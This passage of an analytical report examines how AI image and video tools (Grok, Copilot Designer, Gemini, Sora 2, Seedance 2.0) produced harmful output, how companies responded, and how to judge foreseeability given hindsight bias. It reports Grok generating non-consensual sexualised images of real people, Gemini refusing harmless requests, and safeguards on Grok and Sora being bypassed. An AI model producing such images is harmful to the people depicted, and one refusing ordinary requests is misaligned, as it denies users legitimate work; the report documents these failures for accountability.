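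X announced a wider block on 14 January. The German broadcaster DW quotes the company's statement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. X also said that it would block such images for users in countries where they are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

### How many images Grok made

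Several groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers the days around the launch. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher whose results Nolan reports, counted Grok's posts over 24 hours. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, both made estimates for the whole surge.

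| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours of Grok's posts | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85%, or about 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |

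The New York Times used one AI model to find pictures containing women and a second to identify which of those were sexual. Its reporters then checked a selection by hand. CCDH used a broader definition that included any person in revealing clothing, such as underwear or swimwear. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. Both counts are based on what the pictures show, so they may include pictures that users made of themselves or of imaginary people.

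CCDH sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, so each one stood for roughly 231. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, which scales up to about 3 million. The widely quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is scaled up from 101 images in the sample. With so few, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging people's ages would add to the uncertainty. Vergnolle calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but CCDH did not use a legal definition of a sexualised image, so its count cannot show how many were illegal.

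The problem is still large despite these reservations. Oh found that the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour, while Grok posted thousands.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The 14 January block reduced what Grok posted publicly. In the following week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. One would expect this pattern from a fix aimed at the examples in the news.

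Nine journalists then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, they submitted photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to make the people in them look sexually provocative or humiliated. They invented stories in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to this.

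Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those cases, the reporter had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable. A second round on 27 and 28 January produced 29 sexualised images from 43 requests (67%). Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the rounds. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the second round is weak evidence of a further fix. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit acts, so their results apply only to milder images.

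Fontana and colleagues measured what still appeared in public between 19 February and 27 March. They used ten accounts to collect Grok's latest replies at random times of day, and gathered about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied one. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrieved pictures. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

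X may have removed some of the missing pictures for breaking its rules, so the share is somewhat uncertain. But even if all 1,436 unretrievable conversations had contained such an image, the share would have been only 5.8%.

CCDH's 65% and the later figure of about 3% measure different things, so the fall between them doesn't show how well the restrictions worked. CCDH counted images and included anyone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations and required an explicit request. Neither figure is a failure rate, the share of such requests that Grok granted. The overall share can fall because limiting the feature to subscribers reduces the number of people asking, or because Grok refuses more often, as it should with the block in place. Reuters' figures of 82% and 67% come much closer to a failure rate, and they were still very high after the block.

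A small number of users also requested many of the remaining images. Of the 839 people behind the confirmed cases, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20.3%. X had threatened in January to suspend people who requested illegal images. Not all of the confirmed images were necessarily illegal, but acting against nine accounts would have taken little effort and could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases in the sample.

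Neither January change therefore fixed Grok as a whole. The public account improved a good deal, but the chatbot still granted most of the reporters' requests two weeks after the block. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported further explicit material in June, but this is weaker evidence about whether the changes worked, because a service can host old images long after it stops making new ones.

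### xAI's account and the case for a product choice

xAI and Musk have consistently blamed misuse. In January, Musk said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes cause something unexpected, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. He was not aware, he said, of any naked images of minors. This doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, whose definition covered much more than nudity.

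xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. In November 2026, it told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports. It has also pursued users in court. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes its case against a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

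When Reuters journalists asked for such images, they made plain requests and volunteered that the subject had not consented. Grok complied and its rivals refused, so hacking cannot explain the difference. Some users did trade tricks for getting round Grok's limits, and people who ask for such images are responsible for asking.

Virginia and Oregon, which sued the companies in November 2026, offer a different explanation. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", intended to attract users to a product that lagged behind its competitors. It cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. These are allegations, and both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports.

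Some of that reporting points to a deliberate change of direction. Siddiqui and colleagues found that in spring 2025, xAI asked staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and other disturbing material. The company had originally told several teams to skip such content so that Grok would not learn to make it, but it had relaxed this rule by the summer. Meanwhile, Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Daily downloads of the app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. The rise shows that the controversy did not drive customers away, but not that anyone had planned it.

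xAI made two separate choices, which are easy to confuse. The first was to allow nudity in pictures of imaginary adults. Musk defended this openly, comparing it to what an R-rated film may show, and a company can make that choice without harming anyone in particular. The second was to let people alter photographs of real people with so few checks. xAI didn't need the second to have the first, because in August 2025 "Spicy" had allowed nudity while excluding uploaded photographs. Keeping that separation would have cost xAI little of its legitimate business.

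xAI had ample reason to expect this kind of harm, because it had designed Grok to reply publicly and the June post had already shown how far Grok's altered pictures could spread. It may have expected only occasional misuse, though, and not a craze that produced hundreds of thousands of images a day. No earlier image tool had combined easy editing with such a large public audience.

The time it took to respond fits this reading. After X's safety team responded to the complaints on 3 January, the companies could no longer say they hadn't noticed the problem, yet the first limit came six days later. Engineers may have needed some of that time, but the companies could have quickly switched off edits to real photographs as a temporary measure.

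### Copilot Designer and three months of internal reports

An earlier case at Microsoft shows how long a company can leave a reported fault unfixed before publicity prompts it to act. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024), Microsoft launched its image generator in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator. It later ran on DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released that autumn.

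Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested Copilot Designer in his free time. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that he could easily make it produce sexualised images of women and pictures of teenagers with guns. He was especially concerned that it sometimes added harmful content to a harmless request. In a letter that The Durango Herald quotes, he gave the prompt "car accident" as an example.

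By early March 2024, Jones had spent three months trying to get his concerns addressed. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, but the company refused. He also alleged that its legal team had blocked his attempts to alert the public. On 6 March, he wrote to the FTC and Microsoft's board (Fortune, 2024), and CNBC published the story the same day. Microsoft replied that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for such problems.

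Two days later, CNBC reported that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts from its earlier story, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", but "car accident" still produced disturbing pictures. The blocks left much of the underlying behaviour in place and also prevented people from using those phrases for harmless purposes.

Microsoft was able to block these phrases within two days, so the time needed to build the fix cannot explain the three months before it. Microsoft must have spent most of that time deciding what to do, or getting Jones's reports to someone who could decide. Jones had asked for much more than a list of blocked words, and Microsoft could reasonably have thought that withdrawing a popular product was too drastic. It had also recently added safeguards against pornographic deepfakes. But it could have blocked the phrases sooner without withdrawing the product.

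By the time of the press coverage, Microsoft had a detailed description of the problem from an employee, Jones, and had kept the tool available anyway. Jones made his reports months after launch, so they can't show what Microsoft expected beforehand.

### Gemini and a correction that went too far

Google had the opposite problem with its Gemini chatbot, where an attempt to prevent harm caused the fault. Earlier image generators tended to draw white people, often men, unless the user asked for someone else. Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people and added image generation at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users began sharing historical pictures that were plainly wrong, such as German soldiers of 1943 drawn as Black and Asian people. Google acknowledged the inaccuracies on 21 February and paused all new pictures of people the next day.

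Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post on 23 February. He wrote that the tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

In Raghavan's account, Google failed to foresee a side effect. The company had no obvious commercial reason to want inaccurate historical pictures, which did nothing to make the product more popular. A tester could still have found the fault easily by requesting pictures of a few dozen historical groups, such as medieval kings or soldiers in a particular war. But a test that measured only how varied the people were would have counted the inaccurate pictures of soldiers as a success.

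Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within about two days of the public complaints. This immediately ended the inaccurate pictures of historical figures, but it also blocked every harmless picture of a person. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within weeks. Google began to restore it only in late August, about six months after the pause, and at first only for paying customers.

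### Counting from notice and from publicity

| First fix | From release | From first known notice | From publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Designer: some prompts blocked by 8 March 2024 | About a year | About three months, from Jones's first reports | At most two days, from CNBC's story |
| Gemini: pictures of people paused on 22 February 2024 | About three weeks | About two days | About two days |
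| Grok: images on X limited to subscribers on 9 January 2026 | 11 days, from the edit feature | About seven months, from the June 2025 post | Seven days, from the French government's complaint |

The companies' order depends on which column is used. xAI was the fastest counting from release, and Microsoft was by far the slowest. Microsoft was as fast as Google counting from publicity. Google took days from the first known notice, while the other two took months. Google's figure may be too short, because a tester could have sent an earlier warning that was never published. xAI's 11 days also understate its delay, because people were already using Grok to alter photographs of women in spring 2025.

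Millions of people saw the June post, but the publicity did not produce a quick fix. Grok was still complying with such requests on a huge scale at the end of the year. By January, governments had begun to threaten action, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok. Pressure from those who could restrict the product may have mattered more than the number of people who saw the complaint.

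How much functionality each company gave up is better evidence of a product choice than how fast it acted. Google turned off Gemini's generation of images of people for six months to stop an unintended fault. Microsoft blocked a few phrases and kept Copilot Designer running. xAI first limited the disputed feature to paying customers. That may have been a sincere attempt to make abusers traceable, but the explanation would be more convincing if xAI had applied the same limit to its app.

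## Video models: Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

In the first three weeks of its video app Sora, OpenAI announced four changes to what the app would make. Most reversed a rule the company had chosen. In the actor Bryan Cranston's case, the company already had the right rule, but the software had failed to enforce it. Both kinds of change can happen within days of a complaint, but they are evidence of different things.

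The company released the app on 30 September 2025 together with Sora 2, a model that makes short, realistic videos with sound. Users could record their own face and voice as a "cameo" and decide who else could put them in a video. They needed an invitation to join, but *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports a million downloads in less than five days.

### What OpenAI wrote before the complaints

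OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, names "nonconsensual use of likeness" as one of the model's new risks. The *Sora System Card* for the previous model had already listed misuse of likeness. OpenAI therefore can't claim it overlooked the possibility of people appearing in videos without their permission.

The Sora 2 card described strict safeguards. Users could not generate public figures from a written description, and the app would block videos of real people who had not consented through a cameo. The app also restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people, similar to the limit on Grok's "Spicy" video mode. Outside testers had tried to get around the rules on likeness. OpenAI called its approach iterative and warned that specific safeguards might change.

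The card doesn't mention historical figures, dead people or copyrighted characters. Taken literally, its block on real people would have covered Martin Luther King Jr., who could never have recorded a cameo, so someone who had read only the card would have expected the app to refuse to depict him. But OpenAI told the magazine PCMag that it would "allow the generation of historical figures", as Futurism reports.

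The published test results have a similar gap. OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts and measured how much unsafe output its filters blocked and how much harmless output they let through. The only category about likeness was sexual content, where the filters blocked 98.4% of the unsafe videos. OpenAI published no score for videos that put an actor in an ordinary invented scene or make a dead person look foolish. The card is strong evidence that OpenAI foresaw the misuse of people's likenesses, but it doesn't show whether the company knew how well its block worked.

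### Copyrighted characters

For characters, OpenAI chose the opposite default. The day before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sora would use copyrighted material unless the owners opted out. The company had begun telling studios and talent agencies about the rule during the previous week, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025).

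Users soon filled the app with well-known cartoon characters, including a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu. On Friday 3 October, three days after the launch, Sam Altman announced in a post reproduced by Cartoon Brew that owners would get more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He wrote that the change would come "soon" and that some videos would still slip through, so three days was the time to an announcement rather than a fix. On the following Monday, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, was still demanding "immediate and decisive action". Lee and Masunaga report in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights* that OpenAI later said it had filters for well-known characters and a team of reviewers removing videos the filters missed.

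The opt-out rule was clearly a policy. Altman says in his post that the company had spent a lot of time discussing the matter before launch, and he asks people to expect "a very high rate of change". So OpenAI expected to revise its rules, though not necessarily this one within three days.

Field (2025) reports in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* that Sam Altman seems to have been surprised by the reaction. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that the company had talked to many rights holders beforehand, but that video turned out to affect them very differently from still images. He added that most of those he had spoken to were keen to have their characters in Sora, with restrictions. In *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists*, The Decoder doubts that the company was caught off guard, since it was already facing lawsuits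 and had been through a dispute over pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli.

Both accounts may be right. OpenAI's rule allowed characters to appear without their owners' permission, so the company knew this would happen, but it may have underestimated how much the owners would mind. It could have learned more by asking them earlier. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* describes the contact before launch as little more than a terse notice of the policy a week ahead.

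### Martin Luther King Jr. and the dead

Some users made videos of King stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes. Others made videos of the comedian Robin Williams, whose daughter publicly asked people to stop sending them to her. A clip of King stumbling through a speech was already circulating by 8 October, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

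That day, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's rule, citing "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures, but said that representatives of the "recently deceased" could ask the company to exclude them. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* treats this as a change of position, because the company had at first permitted such videos. OpenAI did not say what counted as recent, so it was unclear whether the estate of King, who had been dead for 57 years, qualified.

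On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. jointly announced that OpenAI had paused videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. WYSU's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that the estate had complained. The pause came 16 days after Sora 2's launch and at least eight days after the clips began to spread. The date of the estate's complaint isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate how long OpenAI took to act on it.

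OpenAI's free-speech reason deserves some weight. If heirs could veto every portrayal, they could block satire, criticism and perhaps history lessons as well as insults. King's daughter Bernice answered that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). She objected to the content, and OpenAI could have met that objection with a narrower rule that allowed portrayals of historical figures but not scenes of them committing invented crimes. That rule would have been harder to build than a block on one man, because a filter would have had to judge what each scene implied about the person shown.

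OpenAI made an exception for King but kept its general rule. Families of other historical figures still had to ask for depictions to be blocked, so they first had to find out what strangers were making. OpenAI could already block depictions of specific people at launch, when it was doing so for living public figures. The objections were also foreseeable, since in California, for example, heirs control the commercial use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. OpenAI appears to have decided that the freedom to depict the dead outweighed these objections, and then changed its mind about King.

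### Bryan Cranston and living performers

Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, found that Sora could reproduce his face and voice without his consent, and took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces the joint statement that OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued on 20 October. The statement says that OpenAI had required performers to opt in from the start, regretted these "unintentional generations" and had strengthened its safeguards. It also says that the launch was "two weeks ago", but the launch was 20 days earlier.

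OpenAI has an obvious motive for calling such videos unintentional. Two people familiar with the talks told Lee and Masunaga that, before launch, OpenAI had informed studios and agencies that actors would also be included unless they opted out. OpenAI disputes this, and the documents from before the complaint support its version. The system card required consent to depict real people. Just before the launch, Reuters reported that the product would not generate recognisable public figures, although rights holders would have to opt out to keep their characters from appearing.

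Cranston's case looks like a defect, because the rule was already right and OpenAI changed the software that enforced it. The two launch rules were also hard to apply together. By default, users could ask for characters but not for actors, yet a character from a live-action series normally has an actor's face. A request for the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad* would fall under both rules. This may or may not be how users obtained Cranston's face, but a tester could have found the conflict by trying a few dozen famous roles.

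TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* quotes the union's president, Sean Astin, calling the outcome "a positive resolution". The people who had complained were evidently satisfied with OpenAI's promises, but the original requests would still need to be repeated to check whether the fix works.

### Why a reversed policy is different evidence

| Subject | Rule at launch | Change | Announced |
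|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | New rule giving owners control, with filters to follow | 3 October, day 3 |
| The recently deceased | Allowed | Representatives could request exclusion | 8 October, day 8 |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | Allowed as a historical figure | Block on one person | 16 October, day 16 |
| Living performers | Banned without consent | Stronger filters, same rule | 20 October, day 20 |

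Two hypothetical video apps show the difference. The first company allows videos of celebrities, and 98 of every 100 requests for them succeed. The second forbids them, but its filter misses four of every 100 requests for them. Both companies announce a fix three days after a public outcry.

The first company could have predicted such videos without a test, because the app was following its instructions. Critics can cite the rule itself as evidence of this, rather than inferring it from the speed of the fix. They still disagree with the company's defenders about whether the rule was reasonable, given the harm the company could expect and the value of what a stricter rule would have prevented.

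The second company had tried to prevent the videos. Its ban shows that it had foreseen the general problem, but it may have believed that its filter worked. To judge the company, we need to know how thoroughly it tested the filter and whether a reasonable test would have found the four failures, and we can infer little about either from a repair made within three days.

We can also learn less about engineering from a quick reversal. The first company may need only an hour to change its rule, and may have spent most of the three days on an argument between its lawyers and its product managers. If it then adopts the second company's filter, four requests in 100 will still succeed. Those four are now defects that need a further repair. Altman described this situation when he warned about videos slipping through.

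A reversal is sometimes an admission that the original policy was wrong, but a complaint can also make a defensible policy too expensive to keep. A threat of lawsuits from the film studios would have raised the cost of OpenAI's opt-out rule even if the company still thought the rule was fair. Companies also loosen restrictions. At launch, Sora restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people, and OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes a later policy that allowed them under stricter moderation. Few people would take that change as proof that the earlier restriction was careless.

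Launching with a provisional policy is a form of iterative deployment. Altman wrote that with a product out, OpenAI could "do more than just theorize". This approach is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the company can undo them, as with an unpopular menu, but less so when they harm people who never joined the trial. OpenAI could stop new videos of King, but it could not retrieve those that users had already downloaded and posted elsewhere. A company that expects to revise a rule after complaints has accepted that some people will be harmed first, and it should be able to explain why it didn't start with the stricter rule and loosen it later.

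### Public Citizen's charge of haste

The American consumer group Public Citizen wrote to Altman on 10 November 2025 to demand that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025) accuses the company of rushing to be first and asking "forgiveness, not permission". Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after an outcry from families and the actors' union.

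Some independent reporting supports the charge. Newcomer reports that OpenAI had barely offered most of its own employees access to the app before launch, in order to prevent leaks. That would have removed an easy source of early warnings. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*, summarising a report in The Hollywood Reporter, adds that OpenAI had no staff dedicated to copyright safeguards at launch and hired a few afterwards. However, the company did use outside testers and ran thousands of test prompts.

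Haste explains the defects in Sora 2 better than it explains OpenAI's policies. Public Citizen cites research in which testers got past the protections against impersonation within 24 hours of launch, so OpenAI could probably have found the weakness with another week of testing. But more time would not by itself have kept SpongeBob or King out of the app, because OpenAI had discussed the rule on characters at length and defended the one on historical figures. It needed to choose different rules, perhaps after listening to the people affected.

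Some other complaints concern the limits of consent. Women who had let other users put them in videos found themselves in fetish content without nudity. They had formally given permission, so a test that checked only for permission would have passed these videos. The group also cites an investigation in which Sora made convincing news-style videos for 16 of 20 false claims. OpenAI had conceded in its card that its filters could not easily detect some deceptive content, and it relied partly on watermarks to identify it. According to Public Citizen, free online tools could remove the visible watermark in under four minutes.

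### The end of the Sora app

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API. The closure ended the app's harmful videos, but it was not a fix made in response to complaints. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson attributes the decision to the company's focus and growing demand for computing power. Downloads had also fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

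Before then, Disney had agreed to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI and to license it more than 200 of the characters that OpenAI had once planned to use without asking. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the two companies ended the partnership when OpenAI dropped the app. The deal shows that at least one large studio was willing to negotiate, so OpenAI might have been able to offer famous characters even if it had asked first. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the model may return, in which case OpenAI will have to choose its launch settings knowing how people reacted to the last ones.

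### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, faced many of the same objections when it released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. A realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely. The Motion Picture Association accused ByteDance of using American films and series without permission on a large scale, and Disney sent a legal demand that it stop. Within days, ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against the unauthorised use of copyrighted works and people's likenesses, but the promise alone doesn't show that those safeguards work.

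ByteDance's promise to strengthen its safeguards suggests that it already had a rule but enforced it badly. Disney alleged something closer to a deliberate policy, that ByteDance had supplied the model with a pirated library of Disney characters. Because ByteDance made its promise under legal threat, the promise is poor evidence of what the company had decided before launch. The model's behaviour in its first days would be better evidence. If it refused most requests for famous characters and missed some, the filter was faulty, but if it granted nearly all of them, ByteDance either had no rule against them or had not seriously tried to enforce it.

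ByteDance had less excuse than OpenAI for being surprised by the complaints. Four months earlier, Sora's users had made videos of film stars and famous characters, and studios, agencies and the actors' union had objected publicly. By February 2026, any reasonable developer of a realistic video generator would have expected similar requests from users and similar complaints from rights holders.

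## Judging foreseeability from the written record

Investigators can look for five kinds of evidence in documents from before a release: an earlier incident, such as the outcry over Sora before ByteDance released Seedance 2.0; warnings from staff or outsiders; a company rule about the behaviour; rival products that already blocked it; and a test that the company either did not run or ignored. Scoring all five for every case makes the cases comparable and stops critics from citing only the most damning document they can find.

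An item scores 2 if a document from before the release describes the hazard specifically enough for a developer to write a test or build a safeguard. A company's later admission also scores 2, because companies rarely invent evidence against themselves. The item scores 1 if the evidence covers only a wider hazard, or if it comes from a later recollection or check. It scores 0 if nobody has found any evidence. Each document counts under only one item, and the maximum total is 10.

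### The five items

A written warning, such as a memo, an email, a forum complaint or an open letter, is strong evidence that a harm was foreseeable, because it shows that somebody did expect the harm with the knowledge of the time. Even a public letter that never reached the company counts, since its writers usually knew less about the product than its developers did. But a large company's staff may raise hundreds of concerns a year, and after a scandal journalists look for the one that came true. A warning is weaker evidence if the same people gave 50 others, just as urgent, about things that never happened.

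A rule that forbids the behaviour scores at most 1, because such bans are common and a higher score would penalise companies for writing rules. A rule that expressly permits it, as Meta's did, scores 2.

Earlier incidents are strong evidence of foreseeability when they were public and involved a similar product. The AI Incident Database is a convenient place to look, but it contains some precedent for almost anything. Richards and colleagues explain that an entry requires only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred or nearly occurred, and that some incidents rest on a single report. The media reports also tend to lack technical detail. One entry concerns a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. The developer of another health chatbot should have learned from that case that such advice was a hazard, but probably could not have determined from press reports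 whether its own model had the same fault.

If a rival's product already refuses the same requests, another developer has recognised the hazard and found a remedy, which is evidence that the hazard was foreseeable and that a fix was feasible. The comparison can mislead if the rival's filter also blocks much harmless use. It can also mislead because people usually test rival products after a scandal, when those companies may have just tightened their filters.

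The last item covers tests. The strongest evidence is a bad result that managers overrode, because it concerns the product they were about to release. A published test that the company never ran is weaker evidence, since researchers publish far more tests than any developer can run, and a test whose name matches the problem may measure something else. This item can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one, because a company that never tests has no bad results on record.

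The same problem affects the whole score. A company that lists every imaginable risk will seem to have foreseen any failure, which puts it at a disadvantage to a company that writes nothing down. The score limits the advantage of keeping no records because it also counts outsiders' warnings, earlier incidents, rival products and published tests. A company with no documents could still score 8. Reducing the penalty for long lists requires comparing the hazard in question with others on the same list.

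### Hindsight bias in the laboratory

Even a fair set of documents looks different to someone who knows what happened next. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the experiments that established this. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence saying that one of those outcomes had happened. For three of these groups, the extra sentence was false.

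In one set of students, those who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them a 57.2% chance. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and outcomes. In every one, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students who did not know the outcome, 5.78 among those who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkas had. An ambiguous email in a company's files may similarly look like a clear warning after a scandal.

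In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered, which is close to what people do when they judge a company's past decision. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

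FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the second experiment. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, finding a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference and estimated the overall effect at only 0.12. The other failed attempt, from 2024, also covered depressive symptoms and reported its result in almost the same words, so the two may describe a single study. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment on scientific results with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The size of the bias in short, neutral stories is therefore uncertain.

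### The flood that made a precaution look necessary

Experiments about negligence are closer to the problem of judging a company. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage. Under Learned Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

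One group heard the evidence in a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard almost identical testimony in a trial, held after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only what the city had known when it decided.

| Group | Decision | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing, no flood yet | Hire the operator | 6 of 25 (24%) |
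| Trial after the flood | City liable | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | City liable | 14 of 25 (56%) |

All three groups saw a memorandum from the city's disaster commission that described several hazards of the new bridge, including flooding from trapped ice or debris, and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. It would score 2 for warnings. Yet about three-quarters of the people who read it before any flood decided that the precaution was not worth the money. A high score means that a company had reason to consider a hazard, but a reasonable company might have considered it and still gone ahead.

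The study was small, and its participants decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury would. People may also be more inclined to assign blame at a trial than at a planning hearing. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge another possible explanation, that people underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. In that case, the planners would have misjudged the risk, not the jurors.

Other studies have found a similar pattern in people more like those who decide real cases. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed jury-eligible citizens a video about a railroad and a hazardous section of track. Judgements before and after an accident differed greatly, but the amount of damage, $240,000 or $24 million, made no difference. Professional training doesn't remove the bias either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises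 a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

The German judges showed this bias when asked whether the specific harm that had occurred was foreseeable, but not when asked whether some harm was foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspected that the second question was too vague, because judges who knew the outcome probably had it in mind while the others had to guess what "harm" meant. We therefore can't be sure that asking raters a broader question would prevent the bias.

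Doctors show a related bias when they judge the quality of a decision. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored written cases out of 10. Each case had two versions, which described the same reasoning by the trainee and differed only in the last sentence, where the outcome was good or bad. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

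But an outcome is sometimes legitimate evidence about the earlier risk, and *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for not considering this systematically. Suppose a launch was equally likely to carry a 1% or a 20% chance of serious harm, which makes the overall chance 10.5%. If harm then occurs, the launch was very probably the riskier type, and an observer should raise the estimate of the original risk to about 19%. This change is correct, but it concerns how dangerous the product was, not what a developer could have known before release.

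### Keeping the outcome from the raters

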